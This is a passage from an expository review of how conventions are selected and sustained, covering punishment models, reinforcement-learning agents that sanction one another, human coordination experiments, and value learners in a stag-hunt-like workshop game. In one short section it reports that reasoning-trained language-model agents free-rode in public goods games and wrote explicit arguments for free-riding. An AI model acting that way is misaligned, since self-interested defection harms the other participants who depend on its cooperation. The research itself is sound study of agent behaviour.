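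A more serious problem is that a technician can write logs and leave the fining to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, call such people second-order free riders. As long as everyone writes logs, technicians earn 4 whether or not they would fine someone for skipping one. When somebody skips a log by mistake, only those willing to fine her pay to do so. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* finds a similar weakness in a model where people cooperate to avoid punishment. Punishers do as well as everyone else while nobody needs punishing, but the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable, meaning the population may not return to it after a small disturbance.

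The prediction changes if writing logs with and without fining are separate actions and all mistakes are equally likely. In the A convention, technicians can stop fining one at a time and have no incentive to start again, so the workshop eventually reaches a point where nobody would fine. Leaving A then takes mistakes by only a third of a large workshop, as it did before there were fines. Leaving B takes the fewest mistakes when the technicians who switch to A by mistake also fine, and the share needed is then 2/(3 + f). A is therefore stable only if 2/(3 + f) is below 1/3, so the fine has to exceed 3 instead of 1.

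The hat rule does worse because only the fines support it. Once fewer than a sixth of the technicians would fine a bareheaded partner, a hat costs more than the fines it avoids, and everyone takes theirs off. Isolated lapses in enforcement can add up over any length of time and end the rule, but introducing it requires a sixth of the technicians to start enforcing it at once. In a large workshop the technicians will therefore spend nearly all their time bareheaded. Log-writing can survive a period without enforcement because it is worth doing when others do it too.

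Boyd and Richerson's remedy is to punish those who fail to punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this a questionable assumption about how real people behave. The remedy also has little effect while everyone follows the rule, because nobody can see who would have punished a violation.

Henrich and Boyd propose a different remedy. People in their model mostly copy whoever does well, but they also have some tendency to copy the majority. Let e be the chance that someone who means to cooperate fails to, φ the cost of punishing and ρ the cost of being punished. When nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, a punisher pays only for other people's errors, so her disadvantage is small and shrinks with e. Copying the majority outweighs it if its weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above about

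eφ/ρ.

With an error rate of 1% and a punishment that lowers the punisher's payoff by a third as much as the target's, a weight of about 0.003 on copying the majority is enough to sustain cooperation. Without punishment, the weight would need to be above one half. Henrich and Boyd think such a high weight is unlikely, since useful novelties could then never spread.

In the workshop, a little conformism would give fining its own basin of attraction, because if a few technicians stopped fining, they would soon start again. But conformism would equally stabilize the fines that enforce the hat rule, so which rule the workshop settles on would again depend on the size of the fines.

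Punishment can also make cooperation stable in games where breaking the rule always brings a short-run gain. In a public goods game, members decide whether to pay into a pot that benefits everyone equally, and each does best to pay nothing. In *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) let cooperators share the duty of punishing at random, so that nobody bears it permanently. In a well-mixed population, this turns the public goods game into a coordination game whose two stable equilibria are full cooperation and full defection. We can then ask which of the two is harder to upset.

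Traulsen and Hauert's review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) comes close to answering that question for costly punishment. In the finite populations it covers, chance keeps moving people between strategies, and punishment emerges only if people can stay out of the public goods game. The population spends almost no time in the state where everyone stays out, but passing through it gives punishers repeated chances to establish themselves. An option that people rarely use can therefore determine which convention lasts, as action X does in Young's three-action game.

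### Learning agents that sanction one another

Computer scientists have also let artificial agents punish one another. None of the experiments described here tests long-run selection, which would require following groups as they leave and return to their customs many times.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies a rule against eating a harmless food. Its reinforcement learners look for berries, some of which are poisonous. The poison acts after a delay, so an agent has trouble working out which berry harmed it. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), reports that agents do better when others punish them for eating the poisonous berry, because the punishment follows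 at once. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry made the agents learn to punish and to comply faster and more reliably.

The pointless taboo can help because it gives agents more opportunities to practise enforcement. This complicates Henrich and Boyd's account, in which rare violations are an advantage because they leave punishers with little punishing to do. Rare violations also give learners little to learn from. The improvement appeared in the middle stages of learning, however, and because the researchers chose the taboos in advance, the experiment can show how a given rule takes hold but not which rule a population would settle on.

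Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, did not fix the rule in advance. In one of their two games, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries, the other half get double from green, and none prefers blue. All do better if they settle on one colour, but each would rather eat than plant. Agents can zap one another with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes 10 points from it and removes it for another 25.

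Every agent can see a public record of who zapped whom and in what situation, and learns from it to predict what the group will punish. It receives a small bonus for zapping when it predicts that the group would disapprove of the target's behavior, and a penalty for zapping otherwise. In effect, Vinitsky and colleagues build in a preference for punishing what others punish, which removes much of the incentive to leave punishment to others.

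In 20 runs, groups of these agents were more likely to concentrate on one colour than ordinary reinforcement learners were, and they earned more on average, even after losses from punishment. But some groups settled on blue. If agents happened to plant blue berries early and zapped those who planted nothing, the others learned to approve of blue and the habit grew. This fits Boyd and Richerson's argument well, since sanctions stabilised a custom that nobody preferred.

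The experiment is much less informative about stochastic stability. The 20 runs show which colour groups reach first, but groups changed little in the later part of training once they had reached one. Vinitsky and colleagues noticed a small drift in groups with a high share of blue, possibly because no agent prefers it. One could test whether blue is easier to leave by starting groups at each colour, keeping their rate of random actions fixed and timing how long they take to leave. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how their agents select an equilibrium.

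After 50 million steps, they also had to stop the agents from updating their predictions. In a second game, where agents must agree on which kind of pollution to clean up, agents that kept updating did well early on, but their earnings then fell quickly. Perhaps once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the agents saw no more examples of it and forgot to punish it. Vinitsky and colleagues could not confirm this, and suggest that the agents may instead have learned to punish cooperators. If forgetting is the cause, the result resembles the workshop example, where enforcement fades when nobody needs fining.

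More recent work has mostly kept the rule fixed. In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer joins a community with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, which it must infer from others' behavior and from public sanctions. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), competing language-model agents receive the rules in their prompts and can report one another. Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removes an agent, which then earns nothing for the rest of the run. Both papers test whether agents follow a rule that someone else has chosen.

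Two further studies use public goods games with costly sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language-model agents choose each round between a group whose members can punish and one whose members cannot. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that traditional models in that experiment sustained contributions of 69–94%, while models trained to reason at length contributed 27–63% and produced explicit arguments for free-riding.

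*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeats a human experiment with language models as the players. It finds that the option to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, though it did in the human groups. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment. In the workshop, fining those who write logs raises the threshold for A, so this kind of punishment would make the inefficient convention harder to leave.

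## Checking the predictions against human groups

Most of the waiting times and shares so far come from models. To see what people do, economists have paid volunteers to play coordination games in the laboratory and studied customs that lasted for generations. A laboratory group starts without a convention, so economists can first observe which one it reaches.

### Groups that depend on their least active member

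The best-known experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students chose an effort level from 1 to 7 in each round, without talking to one another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, sets out the payoffs. A student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of her own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

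Each of the seven effort levels can be a convention, because nobody gains by working more or less than everyone else. Stochastic stability predicts the lowest level, because one person who drops to 1 by mistake makes 1 the best reply for all the others, whereas leaving that level takes simultaneous mistakes by everyone but one. The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of them had reached the predicted effort of 1.

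This result is better evidence about where groups start than about how they switch between conventions. When fifteen people's first choices vary widely, at least one is likely to be low, so the group starts in or near the basin of a low-effort convention and never reaches an efficient one that it could then leave.

The closest thing to a switch came later in the same sessions. The experimenters made effort free for a few rounds, and by the fifth of these 96% of the students were choosing 7. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. A large group is fragile in this game because if each of fifteen people has an independent 4% chance of choosing less than 7, there is a 46% chance in every round that at least one will. But the students had already seen effort collapse once under these payoffs, and the payoffs had just changed, so memory may explain the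 second collapse just as well as mistakes do.

The experimenters also had students play in pairs with the same payoffs. A student who works one unit harder than her partner wastes 10 cents, and one who works a unit less forgoes 10 cents, so no effort level risk-dominates another. When partners changed every round, choices drifted without a clear trend, which fits the absence of any risk-dominant action. When partners stayed together, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. Crawford suggests that students with a fixed partner tried to influence their partner's next choice, a motive that the learning rules discussed so far leave out.

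In a related experiment, groups of nine were paid according to the median effort and lost money for being far from it, so a single person could no longer lower the whole group's pay by choosing a low effort. Nearly every group settled within ten rounds on the median of its first-round choices, though a higher common effort would have paid more. About half the group would have to make mistakes at the same time to leave such a convention, so an experiment this short shows little besides the effect of the starting choices.

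### Games with the workshop's threshold

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments with two-action games like the workshop's. They also ran a new experiment, in which students played sixteen such games at once for 15 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Two players earned 90 points each if both chose the efficient action and 60 each if both chose the safe one, and only the payoffs for a mismatch varied.

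One of the sixteen games has the same threshold as the workshop example, 2/3. A player earns 65 by choosing the safe action against the efficient one, and 10 by choosing the efficient action against the safe one. A player who deviates alone therefore loses 25 when everyone else plays the efficient action and 50 when everyone else plays the safe one. Among 70 students, 44% chose the efficient action in the first round and 10% in the last.

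The next table lists this game and seven of the others. The basin of the efficient action is one minus the threshold, and the action is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than one half.

| Basin of the efficient action | Loss from leaving the efficient convention | Loss from leaving the safe convention | Efficient choices, round 1 | Efficient choices, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 20 | 60% | 50% |
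| 0.33 | 25 | 50 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.47 | 45 | 50 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.53 | 45 | 40 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.57 | 65 | 50 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 45 | 30 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.69 | 45 | 20 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.76 | 65 | 20 | 84% | 97% |

Efficient play is generally more common when the efficient action has a larger basin of attraction, and the relationship strengthens with experience. But efficient play does not jump when the basin passes one half, the point at which the efficient action becomes risk-dominant. With a basin of 0.53, most students had still abandoned the efficient action by the last round. With a basin of 0.57, efficient play rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Risk dominance therefore predicts average behavior fairly well, but not the behavior of a single group.

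Attitudes to risk don't seem to explain this. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another set of students in chances of winning a fixed prize, which in theory makes people indifferent to risk, and found no significant difference by the last round.

First-round choices explain much more. The pooled data include a ten-person session from an earlier experiment, whose game also has a threshold of 2/3. In that session, 90% chose the efficient action in both the first round and the eighth. Among the 70 students, 44% chose it at first, and that share then fell. Error-free learning predicts both outcomes, since one group started above two thirds and the other below. Neither group left an established convention, so these results support the predicted basins of attraction but not the claim about long-run shares of time.

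However, the basins don't predict where people start, which seems to depend a good deal on the setting. In a game with a basin of 0.38, efficient play fell from 47% to 20% among students who played sixteen games at once. Students who played only this game started higher and moved further towards the efficient action, although it was not risk-dominant. To test whether the extra complexity caused the difference, Dal Bó and colleagues gave other students one game with five actions. These students behaved much like those who had one game with two actions, which left the surrounding games as a possible influence. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) also find that when people play a series of similar stag hunts and a convention emerges, it is the efficient one, which replicates a result from 2000.

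### The same threshold with higher stakes

Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, kept the threshold fixed and varied how much players lost by choosing the wrong action. In all three games, the efficient action was the best reply only if more than 80% of the others chose it. It earned 45 against itself and nothing against the safe action. The games differed in what the safe action earned. Groups of eight played for 75 rounds with randomly changing partners. The shares of efficient choices below come from Dal Bó and colleagues' pooled data, which for the first game include a later repetition by other researchers.

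| Safe action against efficient | Safe action against safe | Efficient choices, round 1 | Efficient choices, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 53% | 31% |

All three starting shares are below the threshold, so best replies should lead most groups to the safe convention. Groups moved there faster when a wrong choice meant a larger loss. A player who is the only one to abandon the efficient convention loses 3 in the first game and 10 in the third, and the losses for abandoning the safe convention are 12 and 40. These differences would not matter if mistakes were equally likely whatever the loss. Under logit choice, raising all the losses in proportion has the same effect as making people more sensitive to payoffs, so they should follow their best replies more closely. This could also explain why efficient play declined slowly in the first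 row of the previous table despite a basin of only 0.20, since a student who chose the wrong action in that game lost very little.

The three games also differ in how steady the safe action's payoff is. It earns 42 or 12 depending on the partner in the first game, but 35 or 40 in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the effect of this steadiness from the effect of the stakes. Raising the stakes while keeping the relative spread of the two actions' payoffs constant did not change how often people chose each action. Making the safe action's payoff steadier relative to the other action's led more people to choose it. The paper does confirm that higher stakes make people follow best replies more closely and respond more to what happened before. The 22-point gap between the first and third games in the opening round, before anyone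 could have learned anything, is therefore probably due more to the safe action's steadiness than to the difference in stakes.

### How people depart from their best reply

The long-run outcome depends most on how people make mistakes once a convention exists. The minimum-effort experiments can't show which kind of mistake people make, because play ends up at the lowest effort whether mistakes are equally likely, cost-dependent or deliberate. *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) therefore uses a game in which these models of mistakes make different predictions.

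Twenty people chose between two actions, a and b, for 200 rounds. Each person was paid as if she had met all the others, earning only from those who chose the same action. In one version, eleven people earned more from matching on a and the other nine from matching on b. Before each round, everyone saw a summary of the previous one.

More than 92% of choices were best replies to the population's choices in the previous round. People deviated from their best reply more often when it paid little, but how much the deviation itself paid made no difference. In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) quote deviation rates of 2.25% when a player's best reply was the action they preferred and 20.85% when it was the other action.

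This is strong evidence against equally likely mistakes. It does not fit logit choice well either, since under logit choice the rate depends on the difference between the two payoffs. Deliberate deviation explains more of the pattern. In a survey after the experiment, some players said they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current state. But players sometimes left their preferred action even when it was also the best reply, which people who deviated only on purpose would never have done, so some deviations must have been accidents.

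Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, had people play coordination games on networks and found that 96% of decisions were best replies. Participants deviated less often when doing so lost them more payoff, which supports cost-dependent mistakes. They also deviated less often when the best reply was their preferred option, as Hwang and colleagues point out. Two differences in design may explain part of the disagreement with Lim and Neary. Mäs and Nax's participants knew neither the network nor other people's payoffs, which made it harder to deviate in the hope of leading others. Half of Mäs and Nax's treatments also had only six payoff levels, compared with 80 in Lim and Neary's, so they could measure less precisely how the rate of deviation depended on the payoff lost.

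Hwang, Lim, Neary and Newton later tested for both effects in an experiment where two groups have to agree on a contract. Participants deviated less when deviating meant a larger loss, and they leaned towards the contract their own group preferred. This supports the intentional version of logit choice, which combines both effects.

Some noise probably comes from neither cause. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* tests a model in which people make small errors when they judge what the payoffs are worth, much like the players in Carlsson and van Damme's argument. The paper attributes roughly half of the noise in its participants' strategic behaviour to such errors.

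A gap like the one between 2.25% and 20.85% could change which convention prevails in the workshop, if the workshop is large enough. The best reply earns a technician 4 in the A convention and 2 in the B convention, so people who deviate more when their best reply pays little would deviate more in B. Suppose, for illustration, that technicians err at a rate of 2.25% in A's basin and 20.85% in B's. The first rate is the second raised to the power 2.4, which is above the critical exponent of 2 for a large workshop. For a workshop of ten, the critical exponent is 8/3, which is above 2.4, so in the model where all technicians revise at once, the workshop would still spend about 11 periods in B's basin for each period in A's. A workshop of forty would spend about 13 periods in A's basin for each one in B's.

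This shows that people's deviation rates can differ by enough to reverse the prediction made by counting mistakes. But it doesn't show that real technicians would settle on A. Lim and Neary's two groups wanted different conventions, while all the technicians prefer A, and nobody has measured the technicians' mistake rates.

### What a few hundred rounds can reach

In these two experiments, people deviated 4% to 8% of the time. With a constant mistake rate of 5%, ten technicians would leave the A convention after about 87 rounds on average and the B convention after about 620 million. In an experiment as long as Lim and Neary's, researchers could therefore observe small groups leaving A, the weaker convention, but not B. They probably wouldn't observe a group of forty leaving either one, since even A would last about 24 million rounds.

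Deviations in Lim and Neary's experiment also became rarer over the 200 rounds, whereas models in this field usually use a constant deviation rate. If people keep deviating less often as they get used to a convention, it may last far longer than we would predict from the early rounds, and a rate that falls fast enough could make it permanent.

The laboratory experiments thus provide good evidence of how people learn, which basin they start in and how they deviate. Mäs and Nax also found that deviations hardly clustered in time or in particular parts of the network. This supports the assumption, used to calculate waiting times, that mistakes are independent, at least among people in a laboratory who could not talk. The assumption may not hold where people can organise.

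### Customs that last for generations

Long-standing customs have had much more time to settle. Young and Mary Burke studied sharecropping in Illinois, where a tenant farms the land and splits the harvest with its owner. In farm data from the 1990s, almost all such contracts gave the tenant a half, three fifths or two thirds. Half was usual in the north of the state and a larger share in the south. Within each region, the terms barely varied with soil quality, even though it differs from farm to farm and one would expect owners of better land to demand more.

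Young and Burke explain the pattern with a model in which neighbours influence one another and choose by the logit rule. The model produces agreement within regions and differences between them, as they found. The data are good evidence that custom shapes these contracts, but weaker evidence about why each region has its particular custom. Land is on average more fertile in the north, so owners may get a larger share there partly because of payoffs. A map of contracts at one date can't separate this effect from accidents in how each custom began.

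Hwang and colleagues ask why very unequal customs last, including some that are also inefficient. Young's earlier model predicts that populations will tend to settle on conventions that are efficient and leave no group badly off. Hwang and colleagues explain the unequal customs by who deviates and how large each group is.

Suppose 10 landlords and 30 tenants can follow an unequal contract, which gives a landlord 5 and a tenant 2, or an equal one, which gives each 4. A landlord and a tenant who propose different contracts earn nothing. The equal contract has the higher total payoff. It is also risk-dominant, because the product of its payoffs is 16, compared with 10 for the unequal contract. The counts below are the fewest people in one group who must deviate before the other group wants to switch.

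| Convention to leave | Deviations by landlords | Deviations by tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal contract | 4 | 17 |
| Equal contract | 7 | 14 |

If all mistakes are equally likely, leaving the unequal contract takes at least four mistakes and leaving the equal one takes at least seven, so the equal contract is stable. But the four mistakes are made by landlords, who lose from the change. Hwang and colleagues object that in real cases the disadvantaged defied the old custom. If people deviate only towards the contract that their own group prefers, 17 tenants must deviate at the same time to end the unequal contract, while 7 landlords are enough to end the equal one. The unequal contract is then stable, though it is inefficient and risk-dominated. Tenants are at a disadvantage because they are the larger group, and a large group is less likely than a small one to have the required share of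 its members deviate at the same time by chance.

This reverses Hwang and Rey-Bellet's finding, discussed earlier, that deliberate deviations make the stable division more equal. In this example, the reversal is due to the difference in group size. If both groups had ten members, it would take 6 tenants to end the unequal contract and 7 landlords to end the equal one, so the equal contract would be stable again.

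Hwang and colleagues use segregated seating on buses in the American South as one example of a convention. In their account, a passenger who ignores the custom stops the bus, whichever custom it is. The example fits the model's account of defiance better than its account of persistence, because Southern states and cities also wrote segregation into law, and the police could arrest people who broke it. The fact that the seating rule lasted a long time therefore doesn't show that it would have lasted without enforcement.

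A custom's long life is weak evidence that it is stochastically stable. Suppose a village has used the same contract for 150 years. If the chance of abandoning it were more than about 2% a year, the contract would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting that long, so 2% is a rough upper limit. But stochastic stability depends on how long each convention tends to last relative to the other, and the village's history gives no evidence of how long the alternative would have lasted. Estimating the difference would require observing repeated departures from both conventions under similar conditions.

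Comparing many villages at one date helps test the predictions only if the villages have changed customs independently, and often enough that their original customs no longer affect their current ones. Neighbouring villages copy one another, and many inherited their customs from the same settlers or landlords, so a hundred villages with the same contract may amount to only a few independent observations.

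Historical records are more useful for finding out who deviates. Records of strikes and boycotts show that people often depart from a custom on purpose and together. Hwang and colleagues cite research on the American recession of 1893, when wages were slower to fall in cities that had seen larger waves of strikes in the mid-1880s. They interpret this as a new norm of fair pay that outlasted the conflict that created it. Their model still treats each striker's decision as an independent draw, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If strikers coordinate, as they usually do, 17 tenants out of 30 can act together far sooner than they would if each decided independently, and their numbers may become an advantage.

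## Predicting the conventions of reinforcement learners

Most of the agents described so far could compare their two actions, because they either knew the payoffs and what others had played or saw how well agents using each action were doing. A reinforcement learner usually has neither kind of information. It tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that have brought high rewards.

A common type, the value learner, keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. After every round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

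new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α is the learning rate. It then takes the action with the higher estimate, except that with probability x, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. With two actions, half of these random picks land on the action it already prefers, so its mistake rate is x/2.

This agent departs from the theory in two ways that affect predictions. It updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action, even if its partner has changed a lot since the last time. Engineers also usually lower the exploration rate during training, often almost to zero, whereas stochastic stability assumes that mistakes continue forever.

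### Two value learners in the workshop

Suppose two value learners are permanent partners in the workshop. Neither has learned anything at first, so both choose more or less at random. Against such a partner, A earns 2 on average and B earns 2.5. Each agent's estimate for B therefore rises above its estimate for A, and when one agent turns to B, A becomes less rewarding for the other.

Now suppose both agents already prefer A, perhaps because an engineer first trained them with a partner that always played A. Each agent's partner plays A with probability 1 − x/2. A earns 4(1 − x/2) on average and B earns 2 + (1 − x/2), so A remains better while x is below 2/3. The next table gives the average rewards in both conventions.

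| Exploration rate | Partner prefers A: reward from A | Partner prefers A: reward from B | Partner prefers B: reward from A | Partner prefers B: reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 2.95 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.40 | 2.85 | 0.60 | 2.15 |
| 0.6 | 2.80 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| 0.7 | 2.60 | 2.65 | 1.40 | 2.35 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

When agents explore more than two thirds of the time, only B can last. At lower rates, they prefer whichever convention they have already learned. Training that starts with fully random choices and slowly reduces the randomness therefore tends to produce B, because the agents already prefer B by the time exploration is low enough for A to last.

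If training skips the random phase, the starting estimates matter more. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the agents break ties by coin toss and they never explore. They settle on A only if both choose it in the first round, which happens with probability one quarter. Otherwise at least one agent plays B, earns something and keeps playing it. If the other agent played A, it earned nothing, so its estimates are still tied and it soon tries B too. If the estimates for A start at 4 instead, both agents play A from the first round on.

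With a learning rate of 0.01 and an exploration rate of 0.1, chance is very unlikely to dislodge the A convention later. Under that convention, the learners' estimates for A and B hover around 3.8 and 2.95. The partner's exploration makes the gap between them fluctuate, but it would have to shrink by more than thirteen standard deviations to close. If slow learners like these end a training run on B, they almost certainly settled on it in the early rounds.

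Fast learners leave the A convention more easily than slow ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that explores B three times in a row can make its partner prefer B, and one of the two agents does this about once in 4,000 rounds. To leave the B convention, both agents must explore A together in about seven rounds, with neither trying it alone in between, which happens on the order of once in a trillion rounds. Fast learners that never stop exploring should therefore spend nearly all their time on B, as the theory predicts.

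The switch can take a strange course because the agents rely on old estimates. Suppose both have estimates of 4 for A and 3 for B, and the first agent explores B three times. The second agent earns nothing from A in those rounds, so its estimate for A falls to 2.92 and it turns to B. The first agent goes back to A, earns nothing for three rounds and turns to B as well. Now both earn 2, which lowers their estimates for B to 2.9, just below their old estimates for A. Both try A again in the same round, earn 4 and stay with it. If the first agent's estimate for A had started at 3.9, the two would have gone back to A in different rounds, earned nothing there and ended up on B.

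Counting mistakes is therefore only a rough guide for value learners, since the same three mistakes can lead to either convention.

### How fast exploration can fade

If exploration fades, the agents' long-run behaviour depends on how quickly it fades. For example, in the workshop of ten technicians, the chance of leaving A in a given period, calculated earlier, is about 120ε³ when the mistake rate ε is small, and the chance of leaving B is about 45ε⁸.

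Let the mistake rate in period t be t^(−c), so mistakes fade faster when c is larger. The expected number of departures from a convention is at most the sum, over all periods, of the probability of leaving it. The terms of this sum shrink like t^(−3c) for A and t^(−8c) for B, so the sum is finite for A only if c > 1/3 and for B only if c > 1/8.

When c is between 1/8 and 1/3, the sum is infinite for A and finite for B. The workshop is then certain to leave A whenever it is there, but it leaves B only a limited number of times, so it eventually stays in B forever. When c is above 1/3, both sums are finite. The workshop may then stay in A forever, and its starting point permanently affects the outcome.

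The schedules that still select B lower the mistake rate very slowly. At c = 1/3, the rate reaches 0.1 after 1,000 periods and 0.01 after a million. In a workshop of forty, where leaving A takes 13 mistakes, c can be at most 1/13, and even at that value the rate takes ten trillion periods to fall to 0.1. In practice, engineers often multiply the exploration rate by a constant slightly below one after each episode. The rate then falls faster than any power of t, so the agents get stuck in whichever convention they have reached.

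An inefficient result at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the inefficient convention is stochastically stable, because the agents may have started in its basin of attraction. The test suggested earlier for the berry-planting agents would distinguish between these explanations by measuring how long groups take to leave each convention at a fixed rate of random actions.

### What is proved about learning from reward

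General proofs about reinforcement learners in games are hard to obtain. Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, reviews earlier results. For agents that each keep their own action values, convergence to an equilibrium had been proved only in two-player games where the players' interests are either directly opposed or shared.

Chasparis applies stochastic stability to a simpler kind of learner, the perturbed learning automaton. It keeps a probability for each action instead of a value. After an action earns a reward of u, the learner moves that action's probability a fraction s × u of the way to one, where s is a small step size. Occasionally it chooses at random instead of using its probabilities.

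The method requires positive payoffs, so we add 1 to every payoff in the running game. The payoffs are then 5 for A against A, 1 for A against B, 4 for B against A and 3 for B against B. If an automaton with a step size of 0.05 has a 0.5 probability of playing A, and it plays A and receives 5, its probability of playing A next time rises to 0.625.

Because all payoffs are positive, whatever an automaton does becomes more likely, even if the alternative would have given a higher payoff. Without random choices, two automata eventually repeat one pair of actions forever, and that pair can be a mismatch. Chasparis proves that as random choices become rare, the automata spend almost all their time in states where each repeats a single action. The share of time they spend in each of these states follows from a simplified process in which one automaton makes one random choice and the system settles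 down before the next. This result holds for any number of players and any finite game with positive payoffs.

Finding the stable state requires the probability that a single random choice leads to a lasting switch. Chasparis estimates it as e^(−k/(su)), where k is a positive constant and u is what the agent earns after switching. The resistance to a switch is then proportional to 1/u, and the tree method described earlier applies to the four possible pairs of actions.

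The lowest-resistance tree for the state in which both play B runs from one mismatch to A against A (resistance 1/5), then to the other mismatch (1/4), and then to B against B (1/3), for a total of about 0.78. In the tree for the state in which both play A, each mismatch leads there with resistance 1/5, and leaving B against B has resistance 1 because the first agent to switch earns only 1. The total is 1.4. B is stable because its total is lower, and by the same calculation it remains stable if we add any positive constant to the payoffs.

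However, the estimated chance of a lasting switch is much too low when the new action has a higher payoff than the old one, because it covers only the case where the agent picks the new action every time after the first random choice. In that case of a higher payoff, the probability of choosing the new action rises on average in every round until it reaches zero or one. The chance of a lasting switch is therefore at least the starting probability, s × u. With a step size of 0.01 and a payoff of 5, this is 5%, whereas an unbroken run of the new action has a probability of about 10⁻¹³.

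Switches to a better reply should therefore have almost no resistance. B is still the stable convention after this correction. An agent's payoff first falls from 5 to 4 when it leaves A, but from 3 to 1 when it leaves B, so a move away from B is far less likely to last.

Chasparis also proves that in a class of coordination games all the stable states are Nash equilibria, but the theorem does not determine which equilibria are stable. The running game falls outside this class. The class requires that an agent who switches to a best reply never makes anyone else worse off, but in the running game a technician who stops writing logs for a partner who plays B lowers that partner's payoff from 3 to 2.

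### Computing the answer for a given rule

If a learning rule has a limited number of states, one can find its long-run behaviour without a new theorem by writing down all the transition probabilities and applying Wicks and Greenwald's exact algorithm. They tried it on Young's adaptive play, in which players best-reply to a sample of past plays, with memories and samples of one to four plays. A memory of four already gives 256 states.

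In the standard coordination game, the risk-dominant convention was the only stable one whenever players sampled at least two plays. But when players in the keyboard game remember only one play, each chooses the keyboard the other used last time. Once they mismatch, they swap keyboards every round until one makes a mistake. A single mistake also breaks up either convention, so the two conventions and the two mismatches each occur a quarter of the time. The players therefore fail to match half the time, however rare mistakes become.

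Wicks and Greenwald found another such pattern in a game where two people want to go out together but prefer different events. With a memory of two plays, the pair spent a third of its time at each event and the remaining third in a repeating three-round cycle. Anyone who considers only conventions would fail to predict these outcomes.

The exact method matters most when some transitions are extremely rare, as they are for agents that explore little. In a five-state example, the correct limiting shares of time spent in each state are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. Wicks and Greenwald report that two widely used mathematics programs gave different shares at a mistake rate of 0.001, and that at another rate one program put half the time in each of the first two states.

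A value learner's estimates can take any value in a range, so they would have to be rounded before the algorithm could handle them. In the running game, rounding each estimate to one decimal place between 0 and 4 gives 41 levels. Two agents with two estimates each then have 41⁴ states, about 2.8 million, and adding agents or situations quickly makes the calculation impractical. Simulation is the usual alternative, but a run can end before any rare switch occurs.

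### Q-learners in a tied stag hunt

Learning agents play stag hunts in two 2026 papers, *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi) and *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues). In both games, stag is the efficient action and hare the cautious one. It helps to check which convention is risk-dominant before interpreting the results.

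| Game | Efficient action against itself | Efficient against cautious | Cautious against efficient | Cautious against itself | Loss from leaving the efficient convention | Loss from leaving the cautious convention | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Waldner and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gonzales and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

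Neither game has a risk-dominant convention, because the two losses are equal. Gonzales and colleagues call hare the risk-dominant outcome, but with these payoffs it is only the more cautious one. Counting mistakes doesn't favor either convention, so any consistent preference must come from how the agents learn.

Waldner and colleagues used Q-learning, the best-known form of value learning, with a table of estimates and a learning rate of 0.01. The agents played 50,000 rounds. Their exploration rate started at 0.3 and fell by half a percent after each of 500 episodes, ending at about 0.024. Two ordinary Q-learners without memory of earlier rounds settled on hare.

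At these exploration rates either convention would have lasted once the agents had learned it, so the early rounds probably decided the outcome. The agents may have settled on hare because its rewards vary less. Stag gives a reward of 3 or 0, while hare gives 2 or 1, so early bad luck lowers an agent's estimate for stag much further than its estimate for hare. The agent then rarely tries stag again, so it is slow to correct the error.

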